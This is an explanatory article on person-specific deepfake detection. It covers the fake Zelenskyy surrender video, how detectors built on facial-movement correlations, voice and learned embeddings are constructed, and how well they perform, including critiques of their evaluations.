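# Detecting deepfake videos of specific people from their facial expressions and speaking movements

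## What does person-specific deepfake detection check?

Person-specific deepfake detection is a forensic method that checks whether a video really shows the person it appears to show. A deepfake is a recording in which AI software has fabricated someone's face, voice or both. The method compares a suspect video with genuine footage of the same person, especially the way their face and head move when they speak.

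On March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and posted a now well-known deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on its website. In the video, which ran for about a minute, he appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The news ticker on the channel's live broadcast carried a similar message, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022).

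The fake did not convince many people for long. Its lip movements were passable, but viewers noticed the wrong accent, and Fortune (2022) described a familiar head sitting crudely on a pale, motionless body. Ukrainian officials had warned of such videos weeks earlier, Zelenskyy answered with a genuine video, and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took the fake down. Posts on the Russian network VKontakte still amplified it. *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, DFRLab, recorded that some commenters in Russia thought Zelenskyy had uploaded the video in desperation and then backtracked.

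This fake was exposed by its poor quality and by a victim who could reach the whole world within hours, but later victims cannot count on either. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) describes the face-swapping fakes of 2019 as low in resolution and glitchy, and those of 2025 as nearly flawless. The targets also vary widely. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated fakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender, which drew roughly 130,000 views in two weeks (gen-ai.news, *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, 2026). A McGill University study found at least 293 social media accounts that used deepfakes, including some of Canadian influencers, to spread divisive political content (Serapio, *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*,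 2026).

### The task

A person-specific detector needs the questioned video and a reference set, which is a collection of genuine videos of the person of interest. The person of interest is the known individual whom the questioned video supposedly shows. The detector has to decide whether the questioned video matches the reference set.

*MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as computing a similarity score S(V, D) between a questioned video V and a reference set D. Software reduces every video to numerical descriptors, and S measures how well those of V agree with those of D. The detector flags V as fake if S falls below a chosen threshold. The definition of S does not refer to fakes or how they are made. *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022) accordingly replaces the usual question, "real or fake?", with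 "is this the POI [person of interest] or not?"

A person-specific detector checks whether a video shows the person it is said to show. It should therefore flag a video of an actor imitating a politician if the video is presented as showing the politician, even if it was filmed with an ordinary camera and contains nothing synthetic. A genuine clip of the politician should pass even if it has a false date or a misleading caption, because a match is evidence about who is speaking but not about whether the stated time, place or purpose is accurate.

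### What each type of fake changes

Some forgery methods leave more to notice than others. To fake a politician with a face swap, a forger films or finds video of a performer, and software replaces the performer's face with the politician's in every frame. A lip-sync fake starts from a genuine video of the politician and changes only the mouth to fit new speech. The actor and director Jordan Peele made an early lip-sync fake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump.

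In a reenactment, which early papers call a puppet-master fake, a performer's head movements, gaze and expressions animate the victim's face. Norman and Farid describe a current variant, the avatar deepfake, which requires only a single image of the victim.

Fully generated video of a real person is a newer type of deepfake, made without altering genuine footage or filming a performer. When OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2, it advertised in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that users could put themselves into any generated scene after one short recording, and that the model could accurately portray a person's appearance and voice. Before OpenAI ended the Sora product in April 2026, Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik had collected Sora 2 videos of real people to test detectors in *ExposeAnyone* (2026).

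In the older types of fake, the forger chooses the voice separately from the video. They can use an impersonator, clone the victim's voice with speech software, or add a genuine recording of the victim from another occasion.

| Type of fake | Appearance | Movement | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Face of the person of interest on the performer's head and body | The performer's | The performer's, or a clone |
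| Lip-sync fake | Genuine except around the mouth | Genuine except for the mouth | A new track: impersonator, clone or genuine speech from elsewhere |
| Reenactment | The person of interest's | The performer's | The performer's, or a clone |
| Fully generated video | Generated to resemble the person of interest | Generated, with no performer | Generated, often to resemble the person's own |

Ordinary face recognition is a poor defence against most of these fakes, because the forger aims to show the right face. Movement is more promising. In both face swaps and reenactments, the face belongs to one person and the behaviour to another, so a detector with a model of how the person of interest moves could detect the mismatch. Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues (2020) built a face-swap detector on this principle in *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior*. A face swap may offer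 a further clue, since it can preserve the performer's facial proportions. A good reenactment lacks this clue, so movement is the only visual evidence.

The performer's skill matters too. A mimic who has studied the victim will leave a smaller mismatch than a stranger would.

A lip-sync fake leaves much less evidence to find, because the brows, gaze and head still move as the person of interest moved them in the original video. Those movements no longer match the mouth, since the head nods in time with the original sentence while the lips form a new one. A detector that averages over the whole face could easily miss this mismatch.

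When a forger uses a performer to make a deepfake, the performer's own mannerisms show in the video unless the performer imitates the victim well. Fully generated video has no performer, so the detector can succeed only if the generator has failed to learn how the victim moves.

A detector that also analyses sound can compare the voice with the reference set. Cozzolino and colleagues' detector does this, so it can detect a fake voice over genuine video.

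### Two families of detector

Most deepfake detectors never compare a video with footage of the person in it. They are artifact-based: they look for traces left by synthesis or editing, whoever appears on screen. Such traces include statistical patterns from the step in which a generator enlarges an image, and seams where software has blended a new face into an old frame. (Norman and Farid reserve the term for traces that a researcher has specified in advance, and call a detector "data-based" if a network learns the traces from labelled examples. Both kinds search for signs of synthesis.)

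Detectors that look for a specific flaw can become outdated, as happened with blinking. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, by Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, recounts that people in the first face swaps blinked too rarely or not at all, because the pictures used to build them seldom showed closed eyes. Researchers published a detector that exploited this, but the next generation of software soon produced faces that blinked, and the detector lost much of its value. Other detectors are networks that learn for themselves which traces of manipulation to look for. Cozzolino and colleagues judge these very effective on manipulation methods that were in their training data and "almost useless otherwise". Recompression and resizing, which social networks apply to nearly every upload, also weaken the traces.

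Artifact-based detectors have the large advantage that they can examine a video of anybody, while a person-specific detector protects only people for whom someone has assembled a reference set. But a person-specific detector doesn't depend on which generator made the fake, because it needs no examples of fakes in advance. The relatively coarse movements it measures also survive compression better than fine pixel patterns do.

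Person-specific detectors differ from artifact-based ones in using a reference set, not in analyzing faces. Norman and Farid's detector uses face recognition software, but only to measure how much a face varies from frame to frame within one video. In a face swap, that variation tends to be unnaturally large or small. The detector is artifact-based because it uses no information about who the person is supposed to be.

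Person-specific detectors differ in how they model a person. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five US politicians. Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, did the same for Zelenskyy after the surrender video. Each model covers only one person and needs hours of footage, at least eight according to Boháček and Farid.

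The alternative is enrolment, in which a network first learns from thousands of other people what tends to distinguish one speaker from another. Adding a new person then requires only a reference set of genuine videos, with no further training. Cozzolino and colleagues ask for at least ten videos of about 30 seconds each. Some recent work combines the two approaches. Shiohara and colleagues train a general model on 445 hours of video of many people, then tune a small add-on to the person of interest. The tuning takes less than 15 minutes for eight reference videos.

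### The hypothesis behind it

Person-specific deepfake detection assumes that people have "distinct (but probably not unique) facial expressions and movements" as they speak (Agarwal et al., 2019). These habits are usually called mannerisms, a term that covers combinations of expression, head movement and gesture. For example, Boháček and Farid (2022) note in *Protecting President Zelenskyy Against Deep Fakes* that Obama tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns.

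Many people must share any one facial or speaking habit, so a detector has to combine a large number of habits in the hope that few people share the whole set. Even then, the founding paper claims only a "soft" biometric, which is weaker than a fingerprint. If mannerisms are not unique, a video that matches the reference set could still show someone else who happens to move in a similar way or has practised doing so.

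A real video can also fail to match a person's usual mannerisms. Boháček and Farid note that mannerisms depend partly on the setting, since a leader may be more formal in a public address than in an unscripted interview. So the hypothesis also needs an assumption not stated in the 2019 wording, that a person differs more from other people than from themselves on different occasions.

### How software describes a moving face

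To compare mannerisms, software has to turn them into numbers. Three kinds of description recur in this field.

An action unit is a numbered facial muscle movement in the Facial Action Coding System, which psychologists devised to record expressions. AU01 raises the inner brow, AU12 pulls the lip corners into a smile, and AU15 lowers the lip corners. The open-source program OpenFace2 estimates the strength of 17 action units in every frame, so a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second yields 300 readings for each. A person's habits show up as relations between these readings. When Zelenskyy smiles, the right side of his mouth turns slightly up and the left side slightly down, and Boháček and Farid found this asymmetry in the correlation between AU12 and AU15.

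A 3D morphable model is a statistical model of the human face built from many three-dimensional scans. It describes the face in each frame with a short list of coefficients, grouped into face shape, expression and head pose. Affatato and colleagues use 80 coefficients for shape, 64 for expression and six for the angle and position of the head, 150 in all. The list contains no pixels, so it leaves out the skin, the lighting and any traces a generator left in the image.

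An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a clip. The individual numbers need not have a meaning that anyone could name, and only the distances between embeddings matter. Training adjusts the network so that, when the numbers are treated as coordinates, clips of the same person lie close together and clips of different people lie far apart. The video network of Cozzolino and colleagues turns each three-second segment into 256 such numbers, and a second network does the same for the sound. A network can also compute an embedding from one of the other descriptions, as MOTIF does with the coefficients of a morphable model.

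### AUC and false alarm rate

Papers on deepfake detection usually report results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A figure well below 50% means that the detector tends to rate genuine videos as more suspicious than fakes.

Suppose a detector ranks ten videos from 1, the least suspect, to 10, the most suspect. The five genuine videos get ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the five fakes get ranks 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair a fake with a genuine video, and in 23 of them the fake has the higher rank. The two exceptions pair the genuine video ranked 7 with the fakes ranked 5 and 6. The AUC is 23 out of 25, or 92%.

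A user, however, needs a decision about each video, so someone has to set a threshold for flagging videos as fake. If the detector flags everything from rank 5 upwards, it catches all five fakes but also flags the genuine video at rank 7. Its false alarm rate, the share of genuine videos that it wrongly flags, is then one in five, or 20%. If the threshold is rank 8, the false alarm rate falls to zero, but the detector misses two fakes. The AUC is 92% either way, so a newsroom can't tell from a high AUC how often the detector will flag a genuine video. Cozzolino and colleagues set their threshold for a false alarm rate of 10%, so they expect the detector to flag one genuine video in ten.

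## How is a detector built from hours of one person's video?

The 2019 detector by Agarwal and colleagues reduces every ten seconds of speech to 190 numbers and learns which values are normal for one politician. Later detectors trained on a single person take the same approach but measure different things.

### From video to 190 numbers

The researchers began with YouTube videos of Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren in formal settings, such as weekly addresses, news interviews and speeches. They selected by hand segments of at least ten seconds in which the politician talked throughout, no other face was visible and the camera hardly moved. This left 12.5 of the 19 hours of Obama footage and 2.2 of the 4.4 hours of Warren footage.

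They then cut ten-second clips from each segment by sliding a window forward five frames at a time. At 30 frames a second, a new clip starts every sixth of a second and shares almost all its frames with the one before. Obama's 12.5 hours yield 207,590 clips.

Of the 17 action units that OpenFace2 estimates, Agarwal and colleagues kept 16 and dropped the eye blink, which did too little to distinguish one person from another. They added four measurements of their own:

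- the pitch of the head, which changes in a nod
- the roll of the head, which changes when it tilts towards a shoulder
- the distance between the corners of the mouth
- the distance between the upper and lower lip

The detector does not use side-to-side head turns, because they depend on whether the speaker faces one listener or a crowd.

Everyone smiles and nods, so the average strength of a smile reveals little about who is smiling. The detector instead measures which movements go together. For each pair of measurements, it computes the Pearson correlation over the clip, a number from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the two rise and fall together, a value near −1 means that one rises as the other falls, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. For measurements x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

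r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Suppose that in five frames a speaker's head is tilted upwards by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees, and the strength of the smile is 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The average tilt is 6 and the average smile strength is 2. The tilt differs from its average by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the smile by −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying these differences frame by frame and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 12. The squared differences add up to 40 for the tilt and 4 for the smile, so the correlation r is 12 / √160, or about 0.95. This speaker's head tilts up as the smile strengthens, as Obama's tends to do.

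Suppose an impostor moves the head in exactly the same way but smiles with strengths 2, 3, 1, 3 and 1. The products add up to −4, and r is about −0.32. Both speakers have an average smile strength of 2, and only the correlation tells them apart.

A real clip has 300 frames instead of five, and the 20 measurements form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. So each clip becomes a list of 190 correlations, which the software treats as a point in 190-dimensional space.

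### Learning from genuine video only

The next step is to find the region of that space where the politician's genuine clips lie. Agarwal and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine, a standard method for detecting unusual data after training on normal data alone. It gives a new clip x the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

Here the xᵢ are genuine training clips, and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the new clip and one of them. Each term is large if the new clip is close to that training clip and shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ. The detector classifies a clip as genuine if its score is positive and fake if it is negative. The score for a whole segment is the median of its clips' scores.

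The two remaining settings are γ, which determines how quickly similarity fades with distance, and ν, which controls how many training clips may fall outside the boundary as outliers. The researchers tried many values of both and kept those that best separated the politician from a sample of other people. The boundary is therefore influenced by genuine footage of other people but not by fakes.

The detector can be trained on genuine clips alone because it can flag any fake whose correlations fall outside the region those clips occupy. Adding fake videos of the politician to the training data might improve it, but this would require a broad collection of fakes, and forgery methods change too fast for anyone to keep one up to date.

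Clips of strangers are a poor substitute for fakes when training a detector. When Agarwal and colleagues plotted the clips on a two-dimensional map, genuine clips of Obama, clips of strangers and lip-sync fakes of Obama formed separate groups. They concluded that a two-class detector trained to tell Obama from strangers would misclassify almost all of the fakes. Such a detector learns only a border between Obama and strangers, and a fake can lie on Obama's side of it without resembling his genuine clips. A one-class detector draws a border all the way around the genuine clips, but it still misses any fake that falls inside.

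### Results for Obama and four other politicians

The researchers tested the detectors on deepfakes and on real video of 1,004 unrelated people and of comedians impersonating each politician. They made the face-swap deepfakes by putting each politician's face on that politician's impersonators, which made the test demanding because the impersonators were already trying to move like the politician. They also had lip-sync and reenactment deepfakes, but only of Obama.

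The table gives the AUC for distinguishing genuine videos of Obama from each kind of test video, first with all 190 correlations and then with a selected 29.

| Genuine Obama against | Clips, 190 correlations | Segments, 190 correlations | Clips, 29 correlations | Segments, 29 correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 95% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Impersonators | 94% | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Face swaps | 95% | 99% | 93% | 96% |
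| Lip-sync fakes | 83% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Reenactments | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

When the detector used all 190 correlations, impersonators were barely harder to detect than strangers, so an imitation of Obama good enough for comedy did not reproduce his correlations. Lip-sync fakes were the hardest to detect, at 83% on clips, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the genuine movements that such fakes preserve.

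Despite these AUCs, the detector would often reject genuine clips in use. If the threshold lets through only 1% of face-swap clips, the detector also rejects 39% of genuine Obama clips. At the same limit for lip-sync fakes, it rejects 70%. The detector does much better on whole segments, which average about 46 seconds for Obama. At the 1% limit, it rejects 4% of genuine segments when the fakes are face swaps and 30% when they are lip-sync fakes.

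The researchers improved the lip-sync result by discarding most of the correlations. They trained 190 detectors, each on a single correlation, and kept the best. They then paired it with each of the remaining 189, kept the best pair, and continued adding one correlation at a time. Accuracy almost levelled off at 13 correlations, peaked on the training data at 29 and slowly fell after 30. With those 29, the AUC rose from 83% to 95% for lip-sync clips but fell from 95% to 93% for face-swap clips.

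The researchers achieved this gain by departing from the original idea. They selected the correlations using 10% of the clips of strangers, impersonators and all three types of fake, so although the final detector trained only on genuine video, fakes had helped determine which correlations it used. Its 95% is therefore weaker evidence of how it would perform on an unknown lip-sync generator than the full model's 83%. The selection may also explain why all of the top five correlations involve the mouth. The best one is between upper-lip raising and mouth width.

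With all 190 correlations, the average AUC on clips of the other four politicians ranged from 92% for Trump to 98% for Warren. Warren's figure was measured with only about two and a half minutes each of impersonation and face swaps. In tests on Obama, strong recompression barely changed the results, but the detector did much worse on interviews in which he looked away from the camera.

### Adding Zelenskyy's arms

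Boháček and Farid adapted this design after the surrender video of March 2022. They collected 506 minutes of genuine Zelenskyy footage from four settings: public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and an armchair. They used software to remove passages with large camera movements, a step Agarwal and colleagues had done by hand.

The new detector keeps the same 20 face measurements and adds 12 for the arms. A program called BlazePose finds the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists in each frame. The software expresses these positions relative to a box centred on the speaker's chest and scaled to the height of the head, so they don't depend on how close the camera is. Each pair of measurements has a correlation, giving 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 in total, of which 190 are within the face, 66 are within the arms, and 240 link the face to the arms.

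In the June 2022 preprint, the two sets of measurements detected lip-sync fakes well when combined but poorly when used separately. The table shows the share of ten-second clips that each detector classified correctly. The last row shows results for the winner of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ran in 2019 and 2020 and drew 2,116 teams.

| Detector | Genuine Zelenskyy | Lip-sync fakes | Surrender video |
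|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 94.7% | 17.4% | 83.9% |
| Arms | 95.0% | 12.1% | 33.3% |
| Face and arms | 97.1% | 94.9% | 100.0% |
| Challenge winner | 93.5% | 13.3% | 1.7% |

The challenge winner, an artifact-based detector, failed almost completely on the surrender video, even though the fake was crude. In the competition, it had scored only 65% on unseen videos, where guessing would give 50%. Boháček and Farid concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, since their model has to protect only one person while the winner has to work on anybody. However, the winner could examine whole videos, while their model had to judge each ten-second clip separately.

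A likely reason the face and arms work so much better together is that the combined model includes 240 correlations between them, which neither of the smaller models contains. In a lip-sync fake the arms, like the head, still follow the original sentence, so correlations between mouth and arms should change even if each looks normal separately. Boháček and Farid expect the combination to remain reliable for at least a few years because hands are difficult to synthesise, but this does not explain its advantage on lip-sync fakes, which do not synthesise hands.

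The published analysis does not test this explanation directly. To find the most useful correlations, Boháček and Farid trained 500 small detectors, each on ten randomly chosen correlations, and compared their accuracy. The top correlation was between the pitch of the head and the height of the right elbow. Lip-sync fakes change neither, so this correlation is very unlikely to have helped detect them. It probably ranked first because the ranking combined results for the fakes with results for footage of other world leaders.

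That experiment also suggests that the Zelenskyy detector relies on many weak clues. A model with only the 20 top-ranked correlations reached 63.4% accuracy, while one with 400 randomly chosen correlations reached 99.5%. For the Obama detector, 13 correlations had been almost enough. The results differ partly because the Obama researchers picked correlations that worked well together, whereas the Zelenskyy researchers ranked each correlation by the average accuracy of the detectors that included it.

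### Adding the voice

The version published in the journal *PNAS* in November 2022 adds eight measurements of the voice. These are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard summary of how the energy in a sound is spread across low and high frequencies. This brings the total to 40 measurements and 780 correlations, some of them between the voice and the movements of the face and arms.

Boháček and Farid set three thresholds, at which the detector would accept 95%, 99% or 99.9% of genuine Zelenskyy clips. The table gives the share of lip-sync clips it caught at the 95% and 99.9% settings.

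| Measurements | Lip-sync clips caught at a 5% false alarm rate | Caught at a 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 19.4% | 12.3% |
| Arms | 15.2% | 1.0% |
| Voice | 70.0% | 6.7% |
| Face and arms | 96.1% | 93.8% |
| Arms and voice | 62.3% | 50.4% |
| Face and voice | 94.4% | 93.0% |
| All three | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Using the voice alone, the detector catches many fakes if the user tolerates false alarms, but very few at the strict threshold. Adding the voice to the face works almost as well as adding the arms. This fits the idea that lip-sync fakes can be detected because they break the links between the face and the arms or sound. On the surrender video, the voice alone was enough to catch at least 93% of clips at every threshold, as one might expect given that viewers had found the accent wrong.

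### Why the perfect scores need caution

The full model also scored 100% on the surrender video and on genuine footage of other people, at all three thresholds. These results call for caution partly because the test included only four fakes: the one-minute surrender video and three lip-sync fakes, two minutes in total, that the company Colossyan made for the study. The hundreds of fake test clips are overlapping segments of these four videos. Because one company made all three lip-sync fakes, they give little idea of how results vary between generators.

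Most of the other test material was genuine video of different people, including Joe Biden, Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin. Boháček and Farid treat these people as stand-ins for the performers who drive deepfakes. That is reasonable for face swaps and reenactments, but it doesn't show how well the detector catches lip-sync fakes, where most of the movement is Zelenskyy's own.

How Boháček and Farid divided the genuine footage is a more serious problem. They cut it into 157,746 clips, with a new one starting about every sixth of a second, and randomly assigned 80% of the clips to training. A typical test clip therefore has two neighbours that each share about 98% of its footage. The chance that neither is in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so for the other 96% of test clips, the detector has already trained on a near-copy.

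This could inflate the scores for fakes as well as for genuine clips. With a large γ, a one-class support vector machine can draw its boundary so tightly that it accepts little beyond near-copies of its training clips. It would then reject every fake and every stranger but accept the genuine test clips, because they are near-copies. It might also reject a new, genuine speech by Zelenskyy. The published results don't show that this happened, but the test cannot rule it out. A better test would use speeches kept entirely out of the training set.

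Agarwal and colleagues were more careful in 2019, taking each politician's training and test clips from different segments, although two segments could still come from the same speech. Their lower scores are therefore probably closer to what a user would get on a new video.

Outsiders cannot easily test the detector because Boháček and Farid withheld the trained model from the public. They did so to keep forgers from using it to check how convincing their fakes were, but they offered it to reputable news organisations, government agencies and forensic researchers.

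### Replacing action units with learned movements

Both detectors depend on facial measurements that people chose in advance. In her doctoral dissertation, *Detecting Synthetic Faces by Understanding Real Faces* (2021), Agarwal conceded that the 20 hand-picked measurements were unlikely to be the best ones for telling many people apart, and that the software measured them reliably only when the speaker faced the camera. Seventeen action units also cannot describe everything a face does.

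*You're not acting like yourself* (Libourel and Dugelay, 2025) uses measurements learned by a neural network instead. The network comes from LIA, a program that makes reenactments from a single portrait. LIA has one network that encodes the appearance of the person in the portrait and another that encodes the pose and expression in each frame of the performer's video. The detector uses only the second network, which turns each frame into 512 numbers.

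The detector takes 40 frames spaced a fifth of a second apart, covering about eight seconds of video. Each frame is represented by a list of numbers, and the 40 lists go into a transformer, a type of network that can relate any moment in a sequence to any other. The transformer learns which patterns over time distinguish the person of interest, so researchers don't have to specify correlations. It outputs a score for whether the movement belongs to that person, and a video's final score is the average over several such sequences.

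Libourel and Dugelay trained a separate model for each of three politicians: Obama, Trump and the former French minister Najat Vallaud-Belkacem. They had less footage than Boháček and Farid, ranging from an hour and a half of Trump to four hours and 43 minutes of Vallaud-Belkacem. They kept training and test videos separate, and used strangers from different datasets for training and testing. For each politician, they made about 500 face swaps and 500 reenactments, far more fakes than the Zelenskyy study had. But they had only about 15 genuine test videos per person, so a few unusual ones could noticeably shift the results.

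| Person of interest | AUC, face swaps | AUC, reenactments | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najat Vallaud-Belkacem | 91.4% | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| Barack Obama | 98.3% | 87.9% | 93.1% |
| Donald Trump | 98.0% | 89.5% | 93.8% |

Reenactments were harder to detect for the two Americans. Libourel and Dugelay explain that a face swap keeps the performer's movements, while a reenactment often stays close to the victim's own expression in the single portrait. LIA also made the reenactments in the test, so the detector shares a component with the generator it has to detect. Libourel and Dugelay doubt that this biased the results much, because the detector does not use the part of LIA that draws the face.

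An artifact-based detector called SBI did better than the learned measurements on the Obama videos, scoring 95.8% to the movement model's 93.1%. SBI also came within half a point of the movement model on the Vallaud-Belkacem videos, but it scored only 78.5% on the Trump videos. The movement model's advantage was that its results varied much less from person to person.

Learned numbers are also harder to interpret than action units, and they can carry information about a face's appearance. When Libourel and Dugelay removed the module in LIA that separates movement from appearance, the AUC fell by about six to seven points for each politician. In their follow-up paper, *Who is driving this deepfake?*, they acknowledge that some appearance information may remain even with the module, and they subtract each sequence's average to remove more of it.

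Libourel and Dugelay trained their detector without fakes, teaching it to separate the politician from strangers. Agarwal and colleagues had warned in 2019 that such a two-class detector would misclassify lip-sync fakes. Libourel and Dugelay tested only face swaps and reenactments, both of which contain a stranger's movements, so their good results do not show whether the detector can catch lip-sync fakes.

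The new method still requires training a separate model for each person. By 2025, Farid, who helped build both the 2019 detector and the Zelenskyy one, had come to see this as a basic limitation. Norman and Farid judge detectors that need a customised model for each individual "unlikely to scale".

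## How can a detector check a person it was not trained on?

Norman and Farid's objection applies to detectors that need training for every new person. A detector can avoid this by learning the more general task of judging whether two clips show the same speaker. Face unlock on a phone works in a similar way. The manufacturer trains one network on many faces, and the phone stores only a description of the owner's face for comparison.

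The five detectors in this section were all trained on VoxCeleb2, a collection of more than a million clips, mostly from interviews, of about 6,000 people. None of them was trained on deepfake videos. To enrol a new person, a user runs the reference set through the trained network and stores the resulting embeddings.

### Learning which clips show the same person

Metric learning trains a network so that the distance between two embeddings reflects how similar the underlying examples are. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) describes a common form of it. For a given example, called the anchor, other examples of the same class are positives and examples of different classes are negatives. Training adjusts the network to move the positives closer to the anchor and the negatives farther away. Here each example is a clip and each class is a person.

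POI-Forensics, the audio-visual detector by Cozzolino and colleagues, trains on batches of 64 segments, eight from each of eight people. Each anchor therefore has seven positives and 56 negatives. For an anchor c, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L(c) = −log [ Σ over the same person's segments e^S(c,k) / Σ over all other segments e^S(c,k) ]

S(c,k) = −‖x(c) − x(k)‖² / τ

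Here x(c) and x(k) are the embeddings of two segments, and S is their similarity, which is highest when the distance between them is zero. The fraction is the share of the anchor's total similarity that comes from segments of the same person. If that share is 1, the loss is zero.

Suppose a batch contains the anchor, one other segment of the same person and two segments of strangers, and τ is 1. Before training, all three other segments lie at a squared distance of 1 from the anchor, so the same person's share is one third and the loss is about 1.10. After training, the squared distances are 0.5 for the same person and 3 and 4 for the strangers. The share rises to about 90%, and the loss falls to about 0.11.

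In practice τ is much smaller, 0.01 in POI-Forensics, so similarity falls quickly with distance and the nearest segments dominate both sums. A segment needs only one close match from the same person for a low loss. This helps with people who move differently in a speech than in an interview, because the network does not have to place both kinds of clip close together.

The loss rewards any clue that separates people, including unwanted ones. Two segments of one video share a room, a camera and the lighting, so a network could match them on these alone. POI-Forensics therefore compares only segments from different videos during training.

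### Behavior-Net: comparing the face with the movement

The face-swap detector that Agarwal and colleagues built in 2020 was an early example of this approach. Its movement network, Behavior-Net, builds on an existing network, FAb-Net, which describes the face in each frame with 256 numbers for head pose, expression and the position of facial features. On their own, these numbers were about as similar between different people as between clips of one person. Behavior-Net combines the numbers from 100 consecutive frames, or four seconds, into a 512-number embedding of how the face moves. Its training concentrates on the hardest comparisons, such as two people who move alike.

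A standard face recognition network provides a second embedding, which represents what the face looks like. The detector compares each embedding with reference clips of everyone enrolled and finds the closest person. It accepts a clip as genuine if both embeddings match the same person and the face match is close enough. In one of the deepfakes that Agarwal and colleagues took from the web, Tom Cruise's face appears on the comedian Bill Hader. The face should match Cruise and the movement should match Hader, so the detector flags the clip. It correctly classified all clips of this fake and of two others.

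The table gives the results for single four-second clips in five larger collections.

| Test videos | Genuine clips accepted | Face-swap clips caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politicians and their impersonators | 99.6% | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| FaceForensics++, mostly news anchors and video bloggers | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| DFD, 28 paid actors filmed for Google and Jigsaw | 93.1% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
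| Preview of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, 66 people | 93.1% | 71.7% | 82.4% |
| Celeb-DF, 59 celebrities | 97.6% | 99.4% | 98.5% |

The low figure for the Facebook videos is due to poor fakes. In many of them, the swap had barely worked and the face still looked like the performer's. The detector checks only whether the face matches the movement, not whom the video is supposed to show. Both matched the performer, so it accepted these clips. Face recognition alone would have shown that the face was not the intended victim's.

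The high figures depend partly on who was enrolled. For FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, Agarwal and colleagues used the first half of each genuine video as reference and tested on the second half. A face swap keeps the movements of the video it was made from, so the detector could match a fake to the performer's own movements seconds earlier in the same recording. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the two halves are not independent, but note that the results differ little from those on the other collections. They also enrolled the performers in the three fakes from the web. A newsroom will rarely know who the performer was. If the performer is not enrolled, the detector can flag a fake only if the face is a poor match for the victim's or the movements are closer to another enrolled person's than to the victim's.

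### ID-Reveal: training against a simulated impostor

*ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) is designed to detect reenactments as well as face swaps. It describes each frame by 62 coefficients of a 3D morphable model: 40 for the shape of the face, 10 for its expression and 12 for the position and angle of the head. A temporal network processes these coefficients about two seconds at a time and turns the sequence into an embedding of 128 numbers.

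Most of the 62 coefficients describe the shape of the face, so the network could learn to recognise people by their bone structure and ignore how they move. That would be useless against a reenactment, which already shows the right face. To prevent it, Cozzolino and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, in competition with the first:

1. The generator receives the average coefficients of one person, such as Obama, and a single frame of someone else.
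2. It produces 62 new coefficients that combine Obama's appearance with the other person's expression.
3. Its training rewards it when the temporal network places the resulting sequence near Obama's genuine clips, while the temporal network's training penalises that outcome.

The generator handles one frame at a time, so it can change what the face looks like but not how it moves. As it gets better at imitating appearance, the temporal network has to rely more on movement. The generator must also be able to convert its output back to the other person and recover the original frame, which keeps it from discarding that person's expression. ID-Reveal therefore trains against a kind of fake that consists only of coefficients and does not depend on any particular deepfake software.

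For the main test, Cozzolino and colleagues used the DFD videos and added 320 reenactments made with Face2Face and Neural Textures. They always took the reference videos from different settings than the questioned video, such as a kitchen scene when the questioned video showed a speech at a podium. The network already worked without the competition with the generator, which raised the AUC on reenactments by about three points and made no difference on face swaps.

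The table compares the AUCs of ID-Reveal, the 2020 detector by Agarwal and colleagues, and the artifact-based detector that won Facebook's challenge. The compressed videos are heavily recompressed copies of the same test videos.

| Detector | Reenactments | Face swaps | Reenactments, compressed | Face swaps, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-Reveal | 87% | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Behavior-Net with face recognition | 78% | 77% | 60% | 61% |
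| Challenge winner | 77% | 98% | 47% | 67% |

Compression hardly affected ID-Reveal, which does not rely on fine detail. Its slightly higher score on compressed reenactments is probably due to chance. The challenge winner was best on uncompressed face swaps, the kind of fake it was trained on, but on compressed reenactments it did no better than guessing.

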